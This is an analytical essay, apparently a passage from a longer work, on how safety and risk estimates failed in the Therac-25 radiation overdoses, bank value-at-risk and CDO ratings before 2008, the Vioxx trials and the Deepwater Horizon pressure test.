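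AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position, and changed the system to tolerate the failure of any one switch. It then told hospitals that the new system was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, while admitting to the FDA that it was not sure what had caused the accident. Fixing switch failures could make the machine that much safer only if they caused practically all the danger. If even one overdose in ten had another cause, eliminating switch failures would make the machine at most ten times safer.

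The claim made the next overdose harder to recognize. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a machine with the new switch system. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of AECL's figure, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault. They x-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes.

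In February 1986 AECL wrote to the hospital that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the burn, and that apparently nobody else had suffered a similar injury. AECL already knew about the Hamilton injury. It may also have known that the Marietta patient was suing, though it told the FDA it first learned of the lawsuit in March.

### The typing error in Texas

The Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only overdose rates above about one in 170 patients. On 21 March 1986, the machine stopped during a treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam hit the patient again as he was trying to get off the table. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

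AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the malfunction. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, recalled asking whether there had been other overdoses and being told that AECL knew of none. The engineers suggested that the patient had received an electric shock, but an independent firm found no electrical fault. The hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator saw Malfunction 54 again, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

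Hager took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what she had typed. In both cases she had entered "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up to change it to "e" for electron, and quickly pressed return through the remaining lines. They eventually found that the malfunction appeared only if they made the correction fast enough. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how quickly to type. An experienced operator was therefore more likely to trigger the fault than an engineer who tested the machine slowly.

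Several parts of the program ran at the same time and shared data. When the operator entered "x", one routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds. The routine should have kept checking for changes to the prescription, but a programming error made it stop after the first magnet. If the operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the magnets were ready, the routine missed the change. It also treated data entry as complete because the cursor had already reached the bottom once.

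Meanwhile, another routine read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed an electron treatment, but the beam still had its X-ray settings. The software appears not to have compared the beam settings with the turntable's position.

### The counter that returned to zero

The last known overdose happened in Yakima on 17 January 1987 and involved a different error. The operator had put the turntable in the mirror position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command to return it to the X-ray position.

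The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain number was zero. During set-up, it repeatedly added one to the number to keep it above zero. But it stored the number in a single byte, which can't hold a value above 255, so every 256th addition returned the number to zero. The operator gave the command at one of those moments, so the program skipped the check. The beam came on at full strength with the mirror in its path, and the patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

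AECL corrected the error by setting the number to a fixed nonzero value. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the error, because someone who gave the command ten times at random moments would have had at least a 96% chance of seeing the check work every time.

Rose attributes the Hamilton overdose and both Yakima overdoses to this error. This is plausible because the two Yakima patients had similar striped burns, but Leveson and Turner say nobody can determine which errors caused the first three accidents.

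### What regulators knew

The FDA let AECL sell the Therac-25 after a premarket notification, the route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The machine gave the same kinds of treatment as earlier accelerators but lacked many of the interlocks that had made them safe.

US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. The FDA apparently did not hear about the Marietta overdose until after the Tyler overdoses. It knew of the Hamilton problem in 1985, but treated AECL's switch repair as a recall for a defect unlikely to cause serious harm.

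In November 1985, Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau told AECL to make two further changes. Dose-rate malfunctions were to end the treatment, so that operators could not resume it by pressing "P", and the turntable was to have an independent interlock. AECL cut the number of permitted retries from five to three and did not install the interlock. The interlock would probably have prevented the last Yakima overdose, but it might not have prevented those in Tyler, where the turntable matched the corrected prescription and the beam did not.

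### The corrective plan

After the second Tyler overdose, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch open, but did not describe the danger. The FDA objected, declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986 and demanded a corrective plan. When the agency asked for a software test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed because it had tested the hardware and software "over many years".

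Hospitals kept using the machines while AECL revised its plan. Gordon Symonds of the Canadian bureau told Rose that stopping them would have meant telling patients they could not have their treatment. After the January 1987 overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine use, and the halt lasted until August. An FDA official wrote that even if the latest correction worked, other software errors might cause serious injuries.

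At a meeting in March, the hospitals' physicists insisted on hardware protection whatever AECL did to the software. The final plan, AECL's fifth revision, included more than 20 software changes, new turntable safeguards, and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. AECL's test results appeared to show that the editing correction did not work. The company explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and agreed to repeat the test.

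The physicist David Judd and an AECL representative then tried to make Yakima's repaired machine cause an accident. They disconnected its safety devices one by one and reloaded the old software, but the new pulse monitor still shut it down. This was much stronger evidence than another trouble-free day of treatments, because the testers had restored known faults.

AECL also commissioned a new safety analysis. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, it assumed one software failure per 10,000 hours for every kind of error, based on the software's past performance. If the 11 machines in use each ran for 2,000 hours a year, they would have about two software failures a year between them. An outside consultant inspected the most dangerous parts of the code and found no errors in the functions that spread the beam and selected its energy, but could not be confident that they were reliable.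 AECL added hardware interlocks for both.

### Gaps in the record

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. For their 1993 article, Leveson and Turner relied on lawsuits, correspondence, government files and AECL's own description of the code. Leveson had been an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. The programmer left AECL in 1986, and neither Leveson and Turner nor the lawyers could learn anything about his training. AECL told Rose that the article was inaccurate in places but refused to identify the errors.

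### What has changed since

Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that engineers still replace hardware safeguards with software, assume that reused software is safe, and leave software out of their risk calculations. She calls the FDA's later follow-through weak. One improvement is that machines now commonly keep detailed records of what they do, unlike the Therac-25.

Leveson would rather have no probability than an invented one. She cites the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence. The navy has lost no submarine certified under the programme since it began in 1963. Before then, it lost one every three years on average. This record does not show how much of the improvement came from refusing to use probabilities.

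Specialists also disagree about how much the Therac-25's user interface mattered. Leveson and Turner considered it a side issue. In *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist lists a poor interface and an obscure error message among the causes of two deaths, along with software bugs and the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently.

Software tools can now find the Tyler error in simplified models of the machine. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) found the Therac-20 strictly more tolerant of operators' mistakes than the Therac-25, and showed that a software correction could remove the difference. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) also identified the danger of changing the mode after selecting it. Both analyses used models built long after the accidents, so they are weaker evidence that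 such tools would have found the error in 1983.

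## Bank risk models and credit ratings before 2008

From the late 1990s, large banks had to check their trading-risk models against their daily results, whereas AECL never had to compare its probabilities for the Therac-25 with what the machines did. For years the banks' models generally passed. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely debts are to be repaid, also relied on models, and they gave their top grade to securities built from risky mortgages.

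In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses from the financial crisis at $1.4 trillion, more than half of them on securities backed by mortgages and other debts (MacKenzie 2011, *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*).

### What value-at-risk leaves out

In the early 1990s banks began to measure their trading risk with value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss they had only a given probability of exceeding over a given period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $50 million at the 1% level, it can expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year.

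Value-at-risk doesn't measure how much a bank will lose on the 1% of days when losses exceed it. Two banks could both have a value-at-risk of $50 million, even if one might lose $60 million on such a day and the other $2 billion. A trader can also add a large risk without raising value-at-risk by selling insurance against a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any day. The bank collects premiums on nearly every day, and the disaster is too rare to affect the 1% threshold much. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, does account for the size of these losses.

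Most banks estimated value-at-risk by calculating what their current holdings would have gained or lost on each day of a recent period, then taking the loss that was exceeded on 1% of those days. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five large American banks whose models used one to five years of data, and about three on average. Markets had been mostly calm in the three years before early 2007.

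### The 1996 rules and their test

Regulators require banks to fund themselves partly with capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee, through which national bank supervisors agree on common standards, amended its capital rules for trading. A bank could calculate its requirement with its own value-at-risk model if its supervisor approved the model. The bank estimated the loss it had a 1% chance of exceeding over ten days, and held at least three times that amount in capital to leave a margin for error.

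Supervisors then checked the model by back-testing, or comparing its past predictions with what happened. The bank counted the days in the past 250 on which it had lost more than its one-day value-at-risk. Four or fewer such exceptions brought no penalty. With five to nine, the supervisor normally raised the multiplier above three. With ten or more, the multiplier rose to four, and the supervisor presumed that the model was faulty.

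This was a weak test. An accurate model has about an 89% chance of passing, with four or fewer exceptions. A model that sets its loss limit too low, so that losses exceed it on 2% of days instead of 1%, still has about a 44% chance of passing. A pass therefore only about doubles the odds that a bank has the accurate model rather than the faulty one.

That calculation also assumes that exceptions occur independently. In practice they cluster, so a poor model can pass every year until a crisis. The Basel test counted exceptions but did not check whether they were clustered. A North Carolina State University study, described in *Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations* (2009), found that regulators' tests did not detect models that failed to account for large market swings.

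### The banks' losses in the crisis

Before June 2007, the five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied almost never lost more in a day than their value-at-risk, the loss that should be exceeded on only one day in 100. During the crisis, three of them did so on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. A rate of 10% means 25 such days in a 250-day year, ten times as many as an accurate model should produce. At the two worst banks, the average value-at-risk was at most 30% of the loss actually exceeded on one day in 100.

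From the early 2000s through the crisis, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%, because the quiet years offset the bad ones. A bank could therefore be right on average about how often it would have large losses and still have far too little capital when they came.

The clean record before 2007 was also partly an artefact of how banks tested their models. Value-at-risk covered only changes in the value of a bank's holdings, but banks compared it with daily results that included fees and interest. This extra income hid some trading losses. Since 2013, Basel rules have required banks to leave such income out of the comparison.

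The models took months to reflect the crisis, although markets changed within days. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, extended the study and found that value-at-risk was too high again after the crisis, as expected of models based on several years of past data. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, also found very inaccurate estimates at seven large international banks, though some overstated their risk even during the crisis.

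### Making safe slices from risky mortgages

Banks used a different kind of model for securities made from mortgages, many of them subprime (loans to borrowers with weak credit records). A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the borrowers' payments. It divided these claims into slices, or tranches, that took losses from the bottom up. Investors in the top slice lost money only after losses from defaults had wiped out every slice below.

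The top slice can therefore be much safer than the average mortgage in the pool. Rating agencies gave such slices their highest grade, AAA, and lower slices grades such as AA, A and BBB. About 80% of a typical 2007 subprime security was rated AAA. According to Wojtowicz's *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (2012), Standard & Poor's (S&P) aimed to give AAA only to slices with at most a 0.36% chance of default over ten years, in line with the record of AAA corporate bonds.

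Whether a top slice deserves this grade depends on how likely the borrowers are to default together. If 1,000 borrowers each independently have a 5% chance of defaulting, there is practically no chance that more than 200 will. But a recession or a fall in house prices affects all of them. Assuming independence would be the same mistake as assuming a reactor's safeguards fail independently.

### The Gaussian copula

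Banks and rating agencies modelled joint defaults with a formula called the Gaussian copula. Heitfield (2008), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations*, sets out a simple version with one shared influence, such as the state of the economy. Each borrower i has an unobserved score:

Yᵢ = √ρ · X + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ

X is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and Eᵢ is the borrower's own luck. The two are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the borrower's probability of default, p. The correlation ρ determines how much the economy affects the score. At ρ = 0 borrowers default independently, and at ρ = 1 they all default together or not at all.

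In a very large pool, individual luck averages out, so the economy alone determines what fraction of borrowers default:

Fraction defaulting = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · X) / √(1 − ρ)]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose that each borrower has a 5% chance of default and that a slice loses money only if more than 20% of borrowers default. Setting the fraction to 20% and solving for X gives the worst economy that the slice can survive:

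X = [Φ⁻¹(0.05) − √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(0.20)] / √ρ

At a correlation of 0.05, the slice survives unless the economy is worse than (−1.645 + 0.975 × 0.842) / 0.224, or about −3.69, which has a chance of about 1 in 9,000. At a correlation of 0.3, the threshold rises to about −1.72, and the chance of a worse economy is about 1 in 23.

| Correlation between borrowers | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|
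| 0.05 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 43 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 23 |

The average default rate is 5% in every row, so an investor who saw only that average could not tell a very safe slice from a risky one. The slice's risk is also sensitive to the default rate. At a correlation of 0.05, raising each borrower's chance of default from 5% to 10% raises the slice's chance of loss from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 50.

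### Slices made from other slices

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) applies the same method to a pool of bonds, loans or slices of earlier securities. Banks bought the BBB-rated slices of subprime mortgage securities, which had been the hardest to sell, and pooled them into CDOs that were mostly rated AAA.

This second round of pooling gave much less protection than the first, which had already averaged out almost all of the borrowers' individual luck. Suppose a bank builds a CDO by taking the slice in the example, at a correlation of 0.3, from each of 100 large pools across the country. If the same economy affects all the pools, every slice starts to lose money when X falls below −1.72. If the slices are also thin, a slightly worse economy wipes them all out, and even the top of the CDO loses everything.

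Real pools differ somewhat, so their slices do not always fail together. But S&P and Moody's, the two agencies that rated most CDOs, assumed a correlation of only about 0.3 between mortgage slices. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency calculated the correlation from the underlying mortgages instead and got about 0.8. They told MacKenzie that they never wrote it up because their method was simplistic and rating these CDOs was not their job at the time. Another interviewee said that assuming even 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB slices unprofitable to create.

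### Predicted and actual defaults

MacKenzie compares the default rates that S&P assumed in its CDO model with what happened to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Assumed three-year default rate | Defaulted by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

AAA slices defaulted about 12 times as often as assumed, but nearly all of them still avoided default. The BBB slices, from which many CDOs were built, defaulted more than 100 times as often as assumed.

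MacKenzie reports that about 30% of mortgage-type CDOs issued in 2005, and over 80% of those issued in 2007, had an "event of default", which typically meant that the pool was no longer worth as much as the CDO owed on its AAA slices. An event of default did not always mean that the CDO had already missed a payment to AAA investors, so these rates are not directly comparable with S&P's limit of 0.36% over ten years. But that difference is far too small to explain the gap. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) lists about $520 billion of write-downs by banks, insurers and asset managers on mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products.

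### Ratings more generous than the model

The agencies did not always follow their own models. For *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) obtained one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would allow to be AAA with the share actually rated AAA. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and on average it exceeded the model's share by 12.1% of the CDO's value. The CDOs with the weakest model results received the largest increases, and those with larger increases were more likely to be downgraded later.

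Griffin and Tang found that factors that might justify an agency's departure from its model, such as an experienced manager or outside insurance, did not account for the increases.

Griffin and Tang also checked how strictly the agency had run the model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down (the paper's main text gives 92.4%). Only 1.4% met the AAA standard. This lapse mattered less than the other adjustments, enlarging the average AAA share by only 2.7% of the CDO's value. They estimate that without the lapse and the adjustments, the AAA notes would have been rated BBB on average.

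### The AAA notes that raised their bets

*Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) examines a product for which the models themselves failed. S&P rated the first constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) AAA in 2006. A CPDO sold insurance against defaults by large companies, covering up to 15 times the money investors had put in. When it lost money, it generally sold more insurance to try to win the money back. It would lose heavily if the price of such insurance rose far enough.

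Gordy and Willemann ran S&P's model of insurance prices 10 million times, starting from March 2007, when insuring a typical set of companies cost 0.316% of the insured amount a year. The simulated price never rose above 1.02% within a year, but the actual price reached 1.445% in February 2008. The unprecedented nature of the crisis may not fully excuse this failure, because the model also assigned a tiny probability to the prices of late 2007, although its makers had the recent example of similar prices in 2002.

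The first CPDO default came in November 2007, eight months after Moody's had given the notes its top rating. The *Financial Times* later reported that Moody's had found a coding error in its CPDO model and had made other changes that offset the effect of correcting it. Gordy and Willemann undid the changes they thought Moody's had most likely made. Even then, none of their 20 million simulations produced prices at the levels seen in the crisis for all the main grades of company at once. They concluded that the coding error was not the main problem, and that model risk, the risk that the model itself is wrong, might make it impossible to rate such products reliably.

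### Thin data

A AAA rating is a claim about very rare events, and the agencies had few relevant observations. Heitfield notes that Moody's corporate bond records, which began in 1970, covered only seven separate five-year periods. In one of his examples, an analyst who used a correlation of 0.15 when the true value was 0.20 would understate a senior slice's risk by more than half. Mortgage securities had an even shorter record, with so few defaults that S&P could not reliably estimate their correlation.

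The available data also came from good years. One study found an average correlation of only 0.06 between the losses of American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002, which made S&P's figure of 0.3 look cautious. House prices had not fallen substantially nationwide since the Great Depression, so the data could not show what would happen if they did.

Limited data can explain a wrong estimate, but it doesn't explain why the agency in Griffin and Tang's study so consistently departed from its model in ways that increased the AAA share. Corrections made in good faith should have lowered that share more often.

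### Issuers who paid for their ratings

The bank that created a CDO chose and paid the agencies that rated it. If it disliked an agency's assumptions, it could break the contract for a small fee and try another agency, which gave agencies a reason to be lenient. The agencies also gave banks free copies of their rating software. A bank could therefore adjust a CDO until it just qualified for the rating it wanted, which made any error in the agencies' models easy to exploit.

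Agencies that had not rated the first CPDOs were more sceptical of them. Fitch concluded in an April 2007 report that the notes did not deserve even AA, and its smaller rival DBRS argued that BBB was as justifiable as AAA. Their scepticism fits the view that fees influenced ratings, though both agencies also had a commercial reason to criticise competitors. The experiment on who pays auditors is stronger evidence of the effect of payment, because the researchers assigned the payment arrangements at random.

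MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies knowingly ignored the danger in mortgage CDOs for the sake of fees. He puts more weight on habit and the division of labour. One group rated the mortgage securities, and another took those ratings as given when it rated the CDOs. For CDOs made from slices of corporate CDOs, a single group handled both stages and traced the risk back to the original companies. The agencies earned fees from both kinds of product, so fees alone do not explain why they analysed one more carefully.

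Some investors clearly believed the ratings. One group of traders at Morgan Stanley expected many subprime mortgage securities to fail and bought insurance on $2 billion of their BBB slices. To cover the premiums, the group sold insurance on about $16 billion of AAA slices of CDOs made up largely of similar BBB slices. The traders were right about the mortgages, but they still lost $9 billion because the AAA slices they had insured also lost value.

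### Capital rules that rewarded low estimates

Banks could hold much less capital against highly rated securities, so buyers as well as sellers could gain from a generous rating. An employee of one agency told MacKenzie about explaining to investors that a CPDO deserved only BBB, though another agency had rated it AAA. The investors agreed, but still welcomed the AAA rating because it lowered their capital requirements.

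Later rules extended the use of banks' own models from trading to ordinary lending. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks that began to use such models for capital requirements in 2007. Because the banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, the study could compare loans under both systems. The models underestimated defaults on the loans whose capital requirements they set, yet banks charged higher interest on those loans. This suggests the banks knew the loans were riskier than their models estimated.

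Value-at-risk models' slow response to changing markets explains their failure better than the same incentive does. The banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study reported too much trading risk before the crisis, even though this raised their capital requirements.

### What practitioners knew

After the crisis, several journalists blamed the Gaussian copula and the mathematicians who used it. *Credit Models and the Crisis* (Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti, 2009) responds that specialists in the field had known the copula's limits for years. The three had published a warning in 2006. A CDO based on 125 companies has 7,750 pairs of companies, each with its own correlation, but traders usually used a single number for all the correlations. They then needed different numbers for different slices of the same pool, which was inconsistent.

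According to Brigo and colleagues, traders kept the formula because, to hedge a CDO, they needed to see how each company affected its value. Most of the better models could not show this, and the few that could were not ready for daily use. Replacing a bank's software was also slow and expensive. For mortgage securities, Brigo and colleagues thought bad data was a bigger problem than the formula. One prospectus they saw listed more than 2% of the properties as being of unknown type.

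The specialists' doubts are a good answer to the charge that they were naive, but a weaker defence of the ratings, because investors who relied on a AAA grade did not see those doubts. The published criticism was also mostly about corporate CDOs. MacKenzie could find only three public research papers on modelling correlation in mortgage CDOs, all from 2007 or 2008. Many mortgage specialists knew that lending standards were falling, and CDO specialists knew how much depended on correlation, but few people knew both.

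### Rules on internal models in 2026

Regulators have restricted banks' internal models but have not abolished them. Under the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, the risk-weighted assets of a bank that uses its own models, the total on which its capital requirement is based, must be at least 72.5% of what the regulators' standard formulas would give. The European Union is phasing in this minimum, which is 55% in 2026 and 72.5% from 2030. In 2023 American regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own credit-risk models to set capital, but did not adopt the proposal.

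For trading, the committee's newer standard replaces value-at-risk with expected shortfall and requires a separate model test for each trading desk. The European Union has postponed these trading rules until 2027. Expected shortfall accounts for the size of extreme losses, which value-at-risk does not, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on the rarest days. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of expected shortfall for their five banks were reasonably close to actual losses before the crisis but too low during it.

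## Vioxx and Deepwater Horizon, where bad test results were explained away

A trial of the painkiller Vioxx in 2000 and a pressure test on the Macondo oil well in 2010 both gave clear signs of trouble, whereas the tests that banks ran on their risk models before 2008 had given little. In each case, the people responsible for Vioxx and the well settled on a harmless explanation and carried on. Merck, which made Vioxx, sold it for four more years. The Macondo drilling rig, Deepwater Horizon, exploded about two hours after the people running the test declared it a success.

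### Why a painkiller might affect the heart

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 leaves the stomach lining less protected, and some long-term users develop bleeding ulcers. Vioxx belonged to a newer group, the coxibs, which mainly block COX-2.

COX-1 also helps blood clots form, and COX-2 helps the body make a substance that prevents them. So a drug that blocks COX-1 might prevent heart attacks, as aspirin does, and a drug that blocks only COX-2 might cause them.

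The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. The approval relied on trials that lasted three to six months and involved patients at low risk of heart disease, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004). The agency's own reviewers had said that heart safety needed more study, as The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports.

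### The VIGOR trial

Merck ran the VIGOR trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to one drug or the other and followed them for a median of nine months. They excluded anyone who took aspirin or had already had a heart attack or stroke. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but five times as many heart attacks.

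The published paper made Vioxx's heart attack risk hard to see. Berman notes in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the paper gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks. Readers therefore saw a relative risk of heart attack of 0.2 for naproxen instead of more than 4 for Vioxx.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug had changed the risk. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart and that Vioxx had not affected it. If so, the Vioxx patients' 20 heart attacks were the normal number, and the naproxen patients, who spent almost exactly as long on treatment, would also have had about 20 without naproxen's protection. They had 4, so naproxen would have had to prevent 16 out of 20, or 80%. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents roughly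 a quarter to a third.

| Heart attacks counted | Vioxx | Naproxen | Share naproxen must have prevented if Vioxx was harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the published paper | 17 | 4 | 76% |
| In the full data | 20 | 4 | 80% |

With so few heart attacks, chance could have exaggerated the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.7 to 20, and at the lower end naproxen could have explained the whole difference by preventing only 40% of heart attacks. But if naproxen prevented a third of heart attacks and Vioxx had no effect, there was only about a 1 in 75 chance that naproxen patients would have four or fewer of the 24. Compared with that scenario, the actual split was about four times as likely if Vioxx doubled the risk and naproxen had no effect, and about 13 times as likely if Vioxx doubled the risk and naproxen also prevented a third of heart attacks. So Merck's explanation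 could have been partly right even if Vioxx was unsafe.

### The three missing heart attacks

The paper left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. Five years later, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors had learned this from a memo that lawyers obtained in Vioxx lawsuits.

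The authors replied that the three cases did not change their conclusions. This is reasonable for the main comparison, as the table shows, but the omission mattered more for the claim that the danger depended on whether patients had a medical reason to take aspirin. All three missing cases were among patients without such a reason. Including them raised that group's count from 9 against 4 to 12 against 4, which made it harder to believe that only high-risk patients were in danger.

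### What the FDA did with the result

Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the agency, wrote that Merck's hypothesis "is not supported by any prospective placebo-controlled trials with naproxen".

In February 2001 an FDA advisory committee discussed the trial. The cardiologist Steven Nissen asked whether the naproxen rate was unusually low or the Vioxx rate unusually high, and thought that naproxen explained at least part of the difference. His evidence came from a trial of aspirin, and the committee's chairman warned that this evidence was weaker than the data they were reviewing. A Merck scientist told the committee that the risk was similar on Vioxx and placebo.

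The FDA did not change the label until April 2002, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, testified to the committee that the agency had kept the new information out of the "Warnings" section and that the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Merck had to show that Vioxx was safe before approval, but once the drug was on sale, the FDA in effect waited for someone to show that it was dangerous.

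### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The evidence came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. About 2,600 patients took either a placebo or 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day, half the dose in VIGOR, for up to three years. Karha and Topol report that 3.5% of those on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of those on placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo rather than naproxen, Merck's explanation could not account for the difference. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, when about two million people were taking it.

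The extra risk appeared only after about 18 months in APPROVe, but within about two months in VIGOR. The FDA memo *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005) mentions two long placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's patients that found no significant difference. Merck therefore had some reassuring data, though not from patients taking the VIGOR dose.

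Estimates of the harm vary widely. A study by Graham and colleagues estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Graham considered this very conservative and told the Senate that the risks seen in VIGOR and APPROVe implied 88,000 to 139,000. The lower figure came from comparing Vioxx with a rival coxib, Celebrex, so it would miss any harm that both drugs caused. Estimates based on VIGOR can overstate the harm, because they count any protection from naproxen as harm from Vioxx.

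### Did naproxen protect the heart?

By 2005, VIGOR was the only large trial that had clearly shown a coxib to be more dangerous than an older painkiller, in this case naproxen. Two others, which compared coxibs with ibuprofen or diclofenac, found no difference. One would expect these results if naproxen were unusually good for the heart, but also if ibuprofen and diclofenac were about as bad for it as coxibs.

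Trials that included naproxen gave mixed results. In one part of the TARGET trial, patients on another coxib had 44% more serious heart and circulatory problems than patients on naproxen. In the other part, patients on the coxib had 21% fewer than patients on ibuprofen. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the rates on naproxen and ibuprofen were almost the same. In ADAPT, a trial in people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, early data showed more deaths, heart attacks and strokes on naproxen than on placebo. Nissen (2006) argued that the way researchers stopped the trial early made its data unreliable.

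The best evidence came in 2013, when the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration pooled the results of hundreds of trials. Coxibs raised the rate of major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by about 37% compared with placebo. Naproxen lowered it by about 7%, with a margin of error from a 31% reduction to a 27% increase. Naproxen may therefore protect the heart slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the VIGOR results.

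### How a negative pressure test works

The drilling company Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon rig and employed most of its crew. In April 2010 the crew had finished drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and were about to seal it and leave it for another rig to bring into production.

During drilling, the crew had kept the well full of heavy mud, whose weight stopped oil and gas from flowing in. Before leaving, they had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, so cement at the bottom of the well would have to hold back the oil and gas instead.

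In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to check for leaks. At Macondo they pumped seawater down the drill pipe, then closed a rubber ring around the pipe so that the heavy mud above no longer pressed on the well below. Next they had to open a valve until the pressure fell to zero, close it and wait. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero and no more fluid comes out. A rise in pressure means something is leaking in.

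The crew could measure the pressure through the drill pipe or through a narrower pipe called the kill line. Both led to the same space below the rubber ring, so the two readings should have matched.

### The evening of 20 April

The fullest account of the test comes from the Chief Counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

| Time | What the crew did | Pressure on the drill pipe afterwards |
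|---|---|---|
| 4:58 pm | Released pressure from the drill pipe, but could not get it below 260 psi | Rose to 1,262 psi |
| 5:26 pm | Released it again, this time to zero | Rose to 773 psi |
| 5:53 pm | Released it to zero through the kill line | Rose to 1,400 psi |
| 7:15 pm | Watched the open kill line for 30 minutes and saw no flow | Stayed at 1,400 psi |

The first bad reading could have been explained by fluid the crew soon saw leaking down past the rubber ring, so they tightened the ring and tried again. But the pressure rose again after they had fixed the leak. About 15 barrels of water also came out, when a sound well would have released only about 3.5, according to BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report*. The final reading of 1,400 psi was roughly what the oil and gas would have produced with no cement in the well.

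BP's witnesses said Jason Anderson, a supervisor in the Transocean crew, attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect". In this theory, the heavy mud above the rubber ring pushed down on it and passed pressure into the well below. Anderson reportedly said this happened all the time. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, the crew would have released the pressure when they opened the valves. The theory also doesn't explain why the kill line showed zero, because pressure in the well should have reached both pipes.

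BP had two managers on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine. Vidrine asked for a new test on the kill line, the pipe named in BP's permit. When no fluid came out, the group accepted this as a pass, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi.

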